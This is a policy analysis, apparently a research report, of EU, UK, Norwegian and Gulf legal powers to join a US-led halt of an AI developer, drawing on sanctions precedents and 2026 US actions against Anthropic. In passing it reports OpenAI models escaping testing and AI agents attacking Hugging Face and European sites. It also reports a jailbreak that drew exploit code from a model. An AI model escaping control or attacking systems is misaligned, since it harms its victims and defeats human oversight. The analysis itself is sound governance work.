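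The Commission might also learn of an emergency late. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a developer up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In a six-day attack like the one on Hugging Face, a developer could meet that deadline and still leave the Commission only a day to respond.

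### Training and internal use

The Commission's powers over a model depend mostly on whether the developer offers it in the EU, and much less on where the chips are. A model that runs in Texas and has customers in Portugal is covered, but a training run at Sines, in Portugal, may not be.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. If OpenAI were training a new model in Portugal, the Commission would not yet have a model to withdraw from the market.

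The Commission might still have grounds to ask questions. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) notes that developers of covered models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A developer that planned to sell the new model in Europe would therefore have duties related to its training. But it's doubtful that the Commission could use those duties to order the developer to stop the run.

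Internal use is harder to classify. Suppose Anthropic's engineers used an unreleased model to write code for its successor. Pistillo says it is an open question whether the Act applies to such cases, but he thinks that, on the better reading, it covers most of them. His main argument is that a developer usually builds the model into a working system before its staff use it, and the Act's preamble treats a model as on the market once such a system enters service. He would exempt only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and he doesn't think product development qualifies.

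The preamble also gives the opposite view some support, since it exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules. Lawyers could also argue about whether the developer was using the system in the EU at all if the chips were at Sines but all the users were in California.

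The July attack raised this problem in practice, because OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers consider such tests exempt. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face.

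If the courts accepted that view, the Commission could act against an unreleased model only after it had left the laboratory. Even if Washington secretly warned the Commission about a model still inside a laboratory, the Commission would have no clear power to stop it.

### Shutting down a site

National security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and the AI Act leaves those national powers untouched. Portugal could therefore decide for itself whether to send police to Sines or disconnect the site. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that governments can't escape EU law just by invoking national security, so a company could later argue that the shutdown was disproportionate. Portugal's lawyers would need to weigh that risk, but Portugal wouldn't have to wait for an EU decision before acting.

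Portugal might have trouble with a more targeted request. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity lets national authorities give data center and cloud companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, but it usually puts a company under the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. That should be Portugal for Start Campus, which runs the Sines site, but it is probably Ireland for Microsoft's cloud business. If Portugal wanted Microsoft to suspend one customer and Microsoft refused, the regulator in charge might be Ireland's. Cutting off the whole building could be legally simpler, though it would do more damage.

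Norway's Security Act gives the government unusually broad power to stop activities that pose more than a minor risk to national security interests, which include Norway's relations with other states. Ministers could therefore cite the alliance with the United States even if a model in Narvik had harmed nobody in Norway. In 2021 the government used the Act to block the sale of Bergen Engines, an engine maker that supplied the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company. It suspended the sale and announced its final decision about two weeks later. If it suspended a data center's operations in the same way, Norway would have joined the US-led action in time and could investigate afterwards.

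The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers a narrower emergency power. They can make emergency regulations within hours, but only if an event threatens serious damage in the UK, so an attack on American companies alone would probably not qualify. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would suit such a case much better once in force, because it would let ministers direct larger data centers to act when national security requires it.

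All of these countries can probably preserve files faster than they can shut anything down. The UK, Norway, Portugal, France and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires members to keep a contact point open around the clock. In a criminal investigation, American officials could ask Portugal to have a company preserve stored data for at least 60 days while they prepared a formal request to obtain it. A hacking attack would presumably justify asking for preservation, but a quarrel between the White House and a developer would not.

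### Why Brussels would want its own evidence

The Commission has to give reasons for its decisions and may have to defend them in court. That would be difficult if it had relied on American intelligence it couldn't disclose.

In October 2001 a United Nations committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, days after the United States had done so. The EU froze his assets two days later. He sued because nobody had shown him the evidence, and in 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him. In 2013 the court also held that the EU needed its own evidence for at least one of the reasons for the listing.

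Kadi's case also shows that the EU can act within days on information from others if its governments want to. The court's first judgment came almost seven years after the freeze. A developer with good lawyers could ask for a temporary suspension much sooner, but the Commission could probably defend a short withdrawal after a visible attack. Its case would be weaker if it had only a warning from Washington.

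The Commission also has a political reason to build its own case. The Trump administration has criticized the EU's digital rules, and Tech Policy Press reports that Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google this year. In *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), Help Net Security expects the new AI powers to add to the tension. If the Commission withdrew an American model the day after a call from the White House, critics in Europe would ask why it takes so long to enforce its own laws against American companies. If the White House had called because of a political quarrel with the developer, the Commission would also be helping the White House punish a critic.

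Europe also faces internal pressure not to react too quickly. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). She wants the Commission to spend some of its limited resources on risks to fundamental rights and society.

None of this has to take months. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential tool for employees of AI companies to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the developer or a victim handed over logs, the experts could probably say within days whether Washington's account was plausible. A formal withdrawal would probably take weeks. By then the developer might well have withdrawn the model voluntarily,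 or American officials might have forced it to.

### Europe's own compute

European governments also want to depend less on American AI. Saran (2026) argues in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain can't rely on its allies and should build more of the technology itself. The EU and several national governments are paying for their own computing power, but these programs are still small compared with what the leading American developers use.

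The EU's main program is EuroHPC, a partnership that buys supercomputers jointly with member states and other participating countries, including Norway. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a twentieth of the number Stargate UAE would need at 1 GW. The chips are from different generations, however. By late 2025 EuroHPC had also selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers and technical support.

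The Commission wants to go further with up to five gigafactories of about 100,000 advanced chips each. If a gigafactory used as much power per chip as is planned for Together AI's Saudi site, it would need about 210 MW. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for the gigafactories in 2025, and Portugal's state development bank led a bid to put one at Sines.

National programs vary a lot. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, and the government aims to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold between 2025 and 2030. France relies more on private money. Its largest project is a planned 1.4 GW campus near Paris, which the French AI company Mistral is developing with Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and Abu Dhabi's MGX. The partners aimed to open it in 2028. If they do, France will have a site, partly owned by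 Abu Dhabi, that is large enough for a request from Washington to matter.

These programs make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies but no less dependent on American chips. A government that had just refused an urgent American request and wanted to order 100,000 more Nvidia processors would have to consider that Washington could start enforcing its license requirement in Europe.

Public compute could also make it easier for Europe to join, since ministries could fall back on Mistral's models if Washington halted OpenAI. Technological sovereignty doesn't require protecting OpenAI, and some European officials might welcome the suspension of an American competitor of Mistral if Europe had helped make the decision.

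### Could Europe forbid companies to comply?

A European government could refuse a US request without a special law. An American order has no legal force of its own in Portugal, for example, so the Portuguese government could refuse by doing nothing. It would need a legal tool only to stop companies such as Microsoft from obeying the US government.

The EU's Blocking Statute, a regulation from 1996, is meant to counter certain foreign laws, but it applies only to those listed in its annex. It forbids EU companies to comply with them, refuses recognition to foreign judgments based on them, and lets companies sue for losses they cause. The listed laws are American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and don't include the chip export rules or any law on AI.

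The Commission could add a law to the annex, but Parliament and the member states would then have two months to object, unless both agreed sooner not to. When the Commission added American sanctions on Iran in 2018, the change took two months to come into force. A company can also ask for permission to comply with a listed law if refusing would seriously harm it or the EU. The addition would bind only companies and people in the EU, such as Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, so OpenAI's staff in San Francisco could still withdraw their own model.

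The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. An American threat to block Portugal's chip imports unless it shut down a site would probably count, but a request alone would not.

The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place, by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population). The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates. It could move faster, but the whole process could easily take a year. The possible responses include tariffs, limits on services and exclusion from public contracts, none of which would keep a data center running.

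So neither tool could work within days. They could still matter in a longer dispute, because a credible threat of retaliation might discourage Washington from punishing a host that had delayed.

The UK can act faster under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets a minister forbid companies in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that reach beyond the foreign country's territory and threaten British trading interests. The minister can make the necessary order without waiting for a vote in Parliament. If Nscale were supplying a developer from a British site and the US government used export controls to make it stop, the British government could, within days, forbid Nscale to comply. It's less clear that the Act would cover an American safety order that had nothing to do with trade. A British government also seems unlikely to use it to protect a system that had just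 attacked someone.

If Washington wanted a copy of a model's weights, the EU's Data Act could also hinder it. Since September 2025, the act has required cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. Model weights would probably count as such data. Microsoft might therefore ask American officials to go through Portuguese authorities, even if it had already stopped the model.

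### If Europe wants a halt and Washington doesn't

It is quite possible that Europe would want to stop a developer before Washington did. Virkkunen has cited loss-of-control incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Punto Informatico reports that some of the agents attacked European websites. Meanwhile, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. It has 120 days, until about 12 February, to settle how the US government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

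The United States and Europe already disagree about which harms justify action. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) wrote on 3 December that European regulators were under intense American pressure to scale back enforcement of that law. The outcome was still open almost a year after the scandal.

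The EU now has a clearer rule for such cases. Since 2 December the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission could use this ban to restrict an American product even if the US government saw no emergency.

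A European halt would stop much less than an American one. The Commission could close the EU market to a model, which would cost a large developer a lot of revenue, and Portugal could shut down Sines, but neither could stop a training run in Texas. Washington might threaten tariffs to make the Commission back down. The Anti-Coercion Instrument fits that case much better than one in which Europe refused to help Washington, because the United States would be using trade to overturn a European decision.

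European officials who had tried and failed to stop a developer would probably be quick to help if Washington later changed its mind. They would already have a file on the company and perhaps a legal case, and an American request would give them the power to enforce a decision they had wanted to make.

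## How allies answered earlier American requests

American allies rarely act within days when the United States asks them to move against a foreign country or company. In the four cases compared here, Europe acted that fast only once, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Otherwise, allied governments took many months or years, or refused. Companies often acted faster than their governments, and some complied with Washington's requests even though their governments objected.

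The table counts from Washington's public move, or from a joint commitment, to the day companies in the allied country had to comply.

| Case | Ally | Starting point | Binding measure | Time taken | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia sanctions | EU | Joint commitment, 26 February 2022 | Central bank ban, 28 February; ban on payment messages for seven banks, 12 March | 2 days; 14 days | Complied |
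| Russia sanctions | UAE | Same | None | – | Many banks restricted Russians, while trade grew |
| Iran sanctions | EU and UK | US withdrawal from the nuclear deal, 8 May 2018 | None; a countermeasure on 7 August 2018 | – | Most large firms with US business left Iran |
| Huawei 5G | UK | US trade blacklisting, 16 May 2019 | Legal direction, 13 October 2022 | 41 months | Began replacing equipment before the direction |
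| Huawei 5G | Germany | Same | Contracts with operators, 11 July 2024 | 62 months | Kept most equipment and negotiated |
| Huawei 5G | UAE, Saudi Arabia | Same | None | – | Kept using Huawei |
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | US export rule, 7 October 2022 | Export regulation, 1 September 2023 | 329 days | US staff stopped at once; sales to China rose before the deadline |

Washington had started lobbying against Huawei before the blacklisting, so the British and German times are, if anything, too short.

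### Russia: two days in Europe, no sanctions in the Emirates

Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the leaders of the European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, the UK, Canada and the United States issued the *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (European Commission, 2022). Their two main promises were to stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves to soften the sanctions and to remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT. SWIFT is a Belgian-based network whose messages underlie most international payments (Stamegna and Boehm, *Russia's war on Ukraine*, 2022).

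The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) imposed the central bank ban on 28 February, with effect the same day. The United States announced its own ban that day, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) notes that the EU had acted the night before. European governments had helped to write the plan and carried it out as fast as Washington did, so this isn't a clear example of Europe answering an American request.

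They were also well prepared. American and European officials had been working on sanctions since late 2021, while US intelligence warned that Russia would invade. Several European governments doubted the warning. France's top military officer, Thierry Burkhard, later told Le Monde that the Americans had been right and that French intelligence had expected Russia to choose another option. Europe drew up plans in response to the warning but imposed its heaviest sanctions only after Russia invaded. It's hard to say how Europe would have answered a request for sanctions before the invasion, because Washington also preferred to wait.

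The allies decided quickly but limited the economic damage to themselves. The EU let national authorities approve central bank transactions needed for financial stability, and the US Treasury exempted certain energy payments. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) banned seven banks from SWIFT and gave everyone ten days to prepare. The EU did not ban Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June, and it left out Gazprombank, through which Europe paid for gas. A host asked to halt a developer might make similar exceptions, for example by ending a training run but letting hospitals keep an older model.

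Norway, which isn't in the EU, said within days that it would follow the EU, and by 18 March it had put the main measures into its own law.

The Emirates abstained when the UN Security Council voted on the invasion of Ukraine on 25 February, saying that "avenues for dialogue must remain open", according to Bloomberg's *UAE Abstained in UN Vote on Ukraine to Put Emphasis on Diplomacy* (2022). Two days later Anwar Gargash, the president's diplomatic adviser, wrote that taking sides would lead to more violence, according to Business Recorder's *UAE not taking sides in Ukraine conflict* (2022). On 2 March the Emirates voted for a General Assembly resolution against the invasion, a change that Qantara's *Stress test for the Arab world* called an about-turn. But the vote did not commit them to any action, and Emirati officials assured Russians that they would enforce only sanctions mandated by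 the UN, where Russia has a veto, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald.

Emirati banks were more careful. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy head of the US Treasury, met them in June 2022, almost four months after the allies' joint commitment. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo* (2022), he told them that Washington could punish a foreign bank for giving "material support" to a sanctioned company even if the money never touched the United States. During that year many Emirati banks stopped opening accounts for Russians, and Sberbank closed its office in the country, according to Smagin (2023), in *Is the Blossoming Relationship Between Russia and the UAE Doomed?*

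Smagin reports that trade between Russia and the Emirates still grew by 68% in 2022, to $9 billion. Emirati deliveries of microchips to Russia rose fifteenfold, although from a low base. American pressure therefore worked much better on the companies that most needed American finance than on traders who could do without it.

The Emirates' refusal in 2022 probably makes them look less cooperative than they would be today. The New York Times report attributes the Gulf rulers' attitude partly to Washington's failure to respond to apparent Iranian attacks on them, and American forces are now helping to defend them against Iran. Russia had also just supported an Emirati resolution at the Security Council, a kind of help OpenAI can't offer because it has no vote there.

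### Iran: governments object and companies leave

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement that had lifted sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear program. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, told foreign companies in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Re-Imposition of Sanctions* (2018) to end the affected business within 90 or 180 days, depending on the type. Companies that had delivered goods by the deadline could still collect payment under older contracts, provided no American person or bank was involved.

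European governments thought Iran was keeping to the agreement and wanted to preserve it. In August the EU's foreign policy chief and the British, French and German foreign ministers said they "deeply regret" the American sanctions (Mogherini, Le Drian and colleagues, *Joint Statement on the Re-Imposition of U.S. Sanctions on Iran*, 2018). The EU also updated its Blocking Statute to forbid European companies to comply with them. The update took effect on 7 August, 91 days after Trump's announcement (European External Action Service, *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force*, 2018).

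By then many companies had already decided whether to stay in Iran. The French oil company Total had a contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field. About a week after Trump's announcement, it said in *US withdrawal from the JCPOA* (2018) that it would leave unless Washington granted it an exemption. American banks took part in over 90% of its financing, and Americans owned over 30% of its shares. It had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States and had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total didn't get the exemption, although the French government and the EU supported its request, according to DW's *French energy giant Total officially pulls out of Iran*.

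Total was typical of large firms. FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that supports sanctions on Iran, looked at 67 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue and found that 31 had announced or hinted within four months that they would leave. The Dutch think tank Clingendael estimates that French companies lost €33 billion in deals, investment and revenue, and German companies €1.6 billion. These figures are rough and probably include a lot of business that existed only on paper.

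The US government warned SWIFT that it could face sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks on the American list, while the EU had tried to bar it from cooperating with the American sanctions, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). On 5 November, the day after the final American deadline, SWIFT suspended some of the banks. According to Inquirer's *US sanctions* (2018), it called the step "regrettable" but said it acted in the interest of the financial system's stability, and did not mention the American threat.

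SWIFT cut off banks in 2018 against the EU's wishes and in 2022 on the EU's orders, and it met the deadline both times. European governments' support seems to have affected how much notice SWIFT got more than whether it complied. SWIFT had about six months' notice in 2018 and ten days' in 2022.

The Emirates never formally joined the American sanctions on Iran either, but their banks closed many Iranian accounts in 2018, Smagin reports. Many Iranians living there also couldn't renew their residence permits. Only the state can grant these, so the government was helping Washington without saying so. An American official who wanted a quick answer from Abu Dhabi might get more by asking for quiet help than by asking for public support.

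### Huawei: the same request, three answers

The United States asked allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, arguing that China could use the company's equipment to spy on those networks or disrupt them. But it couldn't cite a publicly visible attack.

Britain at first turned down most of the request. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of its 5G networks but let it supply up to 35% of the rest. On 15 May, the US Commerce Department cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for future Huawei equipment, because the company would have to use unfamiliar parts. On 14 July, ministers banned purchases of Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove all of it from their networks by the end of 2027.

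Domestic politics also pushed the government that way. In March, 38 Conservative members of Parliament had rebelled over Huawei, and relations with China were worsening over Hong Kong. But the American chip rule gave ministers a technical reason to change their minds without admitting that Washington had been right. They expected the restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The government gave BT, the largest British telecoms company, the time it had requested to replace the equipment, about seven years.

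Ministers then needed a new law to enforce the policy. Parliament passed it in November 2021, and the government issued its binding direction to 35 telecoms companies in October 2022. The companies had started to adapt long before that, so Britain moved faster in practice than the 41 months in the table suggest.

Germany asked for proof before it would ban Huawei. In December 2018 Arne Schönbohm, then head of its cybersecurity agency, told Der Spiegel that a ban would require evidence and that he had none. According to the newspaper Handelsblatt, a confidential Foreign Office paper recorded that at the end of 2019 the United States had passed on intelligence about Huawei's work with Chinese security services. Huawei denied the allegation. Germany still took more than four years to reach an agreement with its three main mobile operators. They agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components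 from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages their antennas by 2029.

The German government had reasons to wait besides its doubts about the evidence. German telecom operators relied heavily on Huawei, and China's ambassador had warned of consequences for German carmakers. Washington's threat to share less intelligence did not outweigh these concerns.

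Gulf operators kept Huawei in their networks. Emirati and Saudi operators, many of them at least partly state-owned, had built much of their 5G with its equipment. The United States offered the Emirates F-35 fighter jets and, according to press reports, wanted them to remove Huawei from their networks. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks, citing cost, technical requirements and limits on how they could use the jets. Two years later, Abu Dhabi did give up Huawei at the AI company G42 to get American chips, possibly because G42 had no substitute for them. The Emirates could buy other fighter jets, and had just ordered 80 from France when they suspended the F-35 talks.

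### Chipmaking machines: eleven months for one regulation

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and very few other companies make the generation just below. The Netherlands was already keeping the most advanced machines from China under American pressure when the United States restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. The United States also required Americans to get a license before helping to make advanced chips there. It wanted the Netherlands and Japan to impose matching controls, because otherwise American equipment makers would lose sales and China would not be slowed much.

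ASML told its American staff within days to stop serving customers in China. The Dutch government took much longer. It reportedly reached an understanding with Washington and Tokyo in late January 2023, told its parliament about the plan in March, published the regulation on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September. The regulation required export licenses for certain machines but did not name China, so the government could present it as its own decision about national security.

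The Dutch regulation didn't need a vote in parliament, so most of the eleven months went to negotiation and preparation. The government was probably waiting partly to avoid acting without Japan, whose controls took effect in July.

The delay worked against Washington by giving Chinese buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as Chinese customers took delivery of machines they had ordered earlier, though most of these were older models that the rules still allowed. A developer with several months' notice of a halt could similarly finish a training run or copy its files.

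### When companies follow Washington instead of their government

Total and SWIFT complied with American demands because they depended on American banks and customers, and because no European government forced them to refuse. The Blocking Statute formally prohibited compliance, but a company could say it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons, and European authorities were reluctant to punish firms already facing conflicting American and European demands.

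Some allied governments have gone further and ordered companies to defy American sanctions. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline so that it also covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries and licensees. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid four companies to comply, and France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser France delivered them, and Washington cut it off from American goods and technology, but lifted the pipeline sanctions in November.

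Nscale has American customers and investors, so it would probably act as Total did unless British ministers clearly ordered it not to. Sheikh Tahnoon controls G42, so Washington could not persuade the company independently of him.

### What the research on sanctions adds

Political scientists have studied many more cases, though most concern sanctions on countries. In *Coercive cooperation*, Martin (1992) studied when other countries join sanctions that one country leads. She analyzed 99 cases since 1945 statistically and examined four episodes in detail, including the pipeline dispute and Britain's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. She measured cooperation by how many countries took part and by a rating of how much help the leading country got.

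In Martin's theory, the leading country usually wants sanctions more than the others do. If it will act anyway, the others can leave the costs to it and keep trading with the target. The leader therefore has to persuade, threaten or pay them, and they have to believe that it will keep its word. Martin finds that they are more likely to believe this when an international institution supports the sanctions and when the leader accepts heavy costs itself. Reagan did little to meet the second condition in 1982. He had lifted the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before, so he was asking European manufacturers to give up Soviet orders while American farmers kept theirs.

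An American halt of OpenAI would pass this test much more easily, because American investors and customers would lose the most. Allies would be more suspicious if Washington halted one developer and let its American rivals take its customers. Institutional support would be weaker, because no international body has the authority to call for a halt.

Statistics like Martin's have a selection problem. They cover only sanctions that a country imposed, so they miss requests that Washington never made because it expected a refusal. A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes threats to reduce this problem. Researchers who used it found that a country's record of sticking to earlier sanctions strongly predicts whether it will join new ones. If this carries over to AI, Norway, Portugal and the UK are more likely to join than the Emirates.

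Researchers have long disagreed about whether sanctions work better when more countries join. Several early studies found that joint sanctions did no better or even did worse, while Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) found in newer data that they succeed more often. The dispute matters less for halting a developer, because a halt requires only that the machines stop, while sanctions have to make a government change its policy.

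In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Bryan Early uses case studies and statistics on US sanctions since 1950 to examine why other countries undermine them. Some countries help the target for political reasons, usually with aid, while others have companies that trade with it for profit. He finds that America's close allies are often among the worst offenders in trading for profit. Their companies see an opportunity when American firms leave, and they expect the alliance to protect them from serious punishment.

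One of Smagin's main examples is Emirati trade with Iran, which he says rose from $2.2 billion in 2001 to $24 billion in 2010, then fell to $15 billion after Washington tightened its sanctions and put pressure on the Emirates. In the New York Times report, the economist Esfandyar Batmanghelidj says that this trade quietly recovered after 2019 and that the Emirates "can calibrate it and turn it up and down".

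Early's findings may be somewhat dated, because much of his data comes from before Washington began to impose very large fines on foreign banks, such as the $8.9 billion that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay in 2014. Total's fear of losing American finance suggests large companies have become more cautious. Trade figures also don't show whether a government encouraged the trade or merely failed to stop it.

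Early's main lesson for countries that host AI data centers is that close ties with Washington can make defying it feel safer. The American bases in the Gulf may have this effect.

### What carries over to an AI developer

How quickly allies act seems to depend mostly on whether there is a visible shock. Europe acted within days of the invasion, but Britain and Germany took years to deal with a danger that officials described and nobody could see. Because the only fast response also followed months of preparation, we can't separate the effect of the shock from that of the preparation. A host that had agreed a procedure with Washington in advance might act quickly on less evidence, but none of these cases tests that.

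Companies' exposure to American law should also matter for AI, and is likely to be greater than it was for Total, because most of the companies involved are American or want American chips. Shared costs matter too, but they look like less of an obstacle for AI. If Norway stopped a model in Narvik, for example, nobody would retaliate against German carmakers.

Earlier requests targeted Russia and Iran, which were adversaries of the United States, and Huawei, a company from a rival power. The biggest difference here is that OpenAI is an American company whose products European and Gulf ministries may use every day. A government could reasonably ask why Washington needs foreign help to control a company based in San Francisco. Voters who approved of freezing Russian reserves might be angry about losing a tool they use at work.

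Europe would also lack the legal route that let it act so fast in 2022. The EU based its Russia measures on Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which it uses for foreign policy sanctions. The article can cover individual companies, but all member states would normally have to agree first, and sanctioning an American developer would be extraordinary. Portugal could act faster under its own law.

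Sanctions can do damage even if some countries don't enforce them. Russia lost access to most of the reserves it held in the West, although the Emirates didn't join the sanctions. But if a dangerous model is running in Abu Dhabi and only the Emirati government can stop it, help from every country in Europe won't make up for an Emirati refusal.

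## How allies reacted to US action against Anthropic in 2026

The US government acted against an American AI developer twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. The first case was a dispute over military use of the company's models. In the second, Washington cited national security but gave no details. It didn't ask any ally for help in either case, so neither shows directly whether a host state would join US-led action. But allied governments had to decide how to treat the company, and these cases are the closest precedents for the decision a host would face. Britain courted Anthropic after the first dispute. After the second action, Britain and the European Commission mainly tried to regain access to its models.

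### The Pentagon quarrel and Britain's offers

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to work on the US government's classified networks, from mid-2025, according to The News International's *Britain woos Anthropic after US defence clash*. By the end of 2025, defense officials also wanted to use its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous military operations. Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards that prevented this, arguing that its models weren't reliable enough for lethal decisions and shouldn't be used for large-scale domestic surveillance.

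In March 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. This excluded the company from government and defense contracts and barred private contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued, calling the designation a punishment, and by April a judge had granted it temporary relief.

British officials meanwhile prepared offers for the next visit of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The offers included help with a larger London office and a dual listing, which would let investors trade the company's shares in London as well as in the United States. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, backed the plan.

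If Washington had asked Britain to deny Anthropic a refuge, these offers would have been close to the opposite of what it wanted. But they were a very mild form of refuge, because a bigger London office would not have put Anthropic's chips or model weights beyond the reach of American courts. The designation applied to American agencies and contractors and placed no obligations on allies, so Britain wasn't defying Washington. Britain regularly tries to attract technology companies and might have made a similar offer without the quarrel.

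Still, British ministers were apparently willing to court a company that the Pentagon was treating as a security risk, so they would probably have been reluctant to help punish it. If Washington had asked for help in March, Britain could have taken a few weeks to consider and then used the American judge's decision as a good excuse to refuse.

It's unclear what the offers led to. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November, and the reports don't show whether a London listing was still under discussion by then.

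### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Amodei a letter. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Anthropic now needed a license to export either model to any country or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Its terms covered both a bank in Paris and a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's headquarters.

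The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

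Washington's order restricted only foreigners' access to the models, but it led to a worldwide shutdown within hours, without help from any data center operator or host government. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using the models inside the company or training a successor.

### Washington's reasons

Lutnick's letter gave legal grounds but no facts, and those grounds do not explain why a British hospital would need a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

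The reason for the US order emerged gradually. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, linked the order to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, published on X two days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a different jailbreak, in which researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

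Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the danger. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

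Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. The company had a lot to gain from this result, and no independent replication appears in the coverage. If the result is right, Washington shut down a model over a capability that a Chinese rival's model already had.

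The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so it's a stretch to call this a release of technology. Commerce could respond that foreign companies can use large numbers of answers to train their own models, but BIS has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

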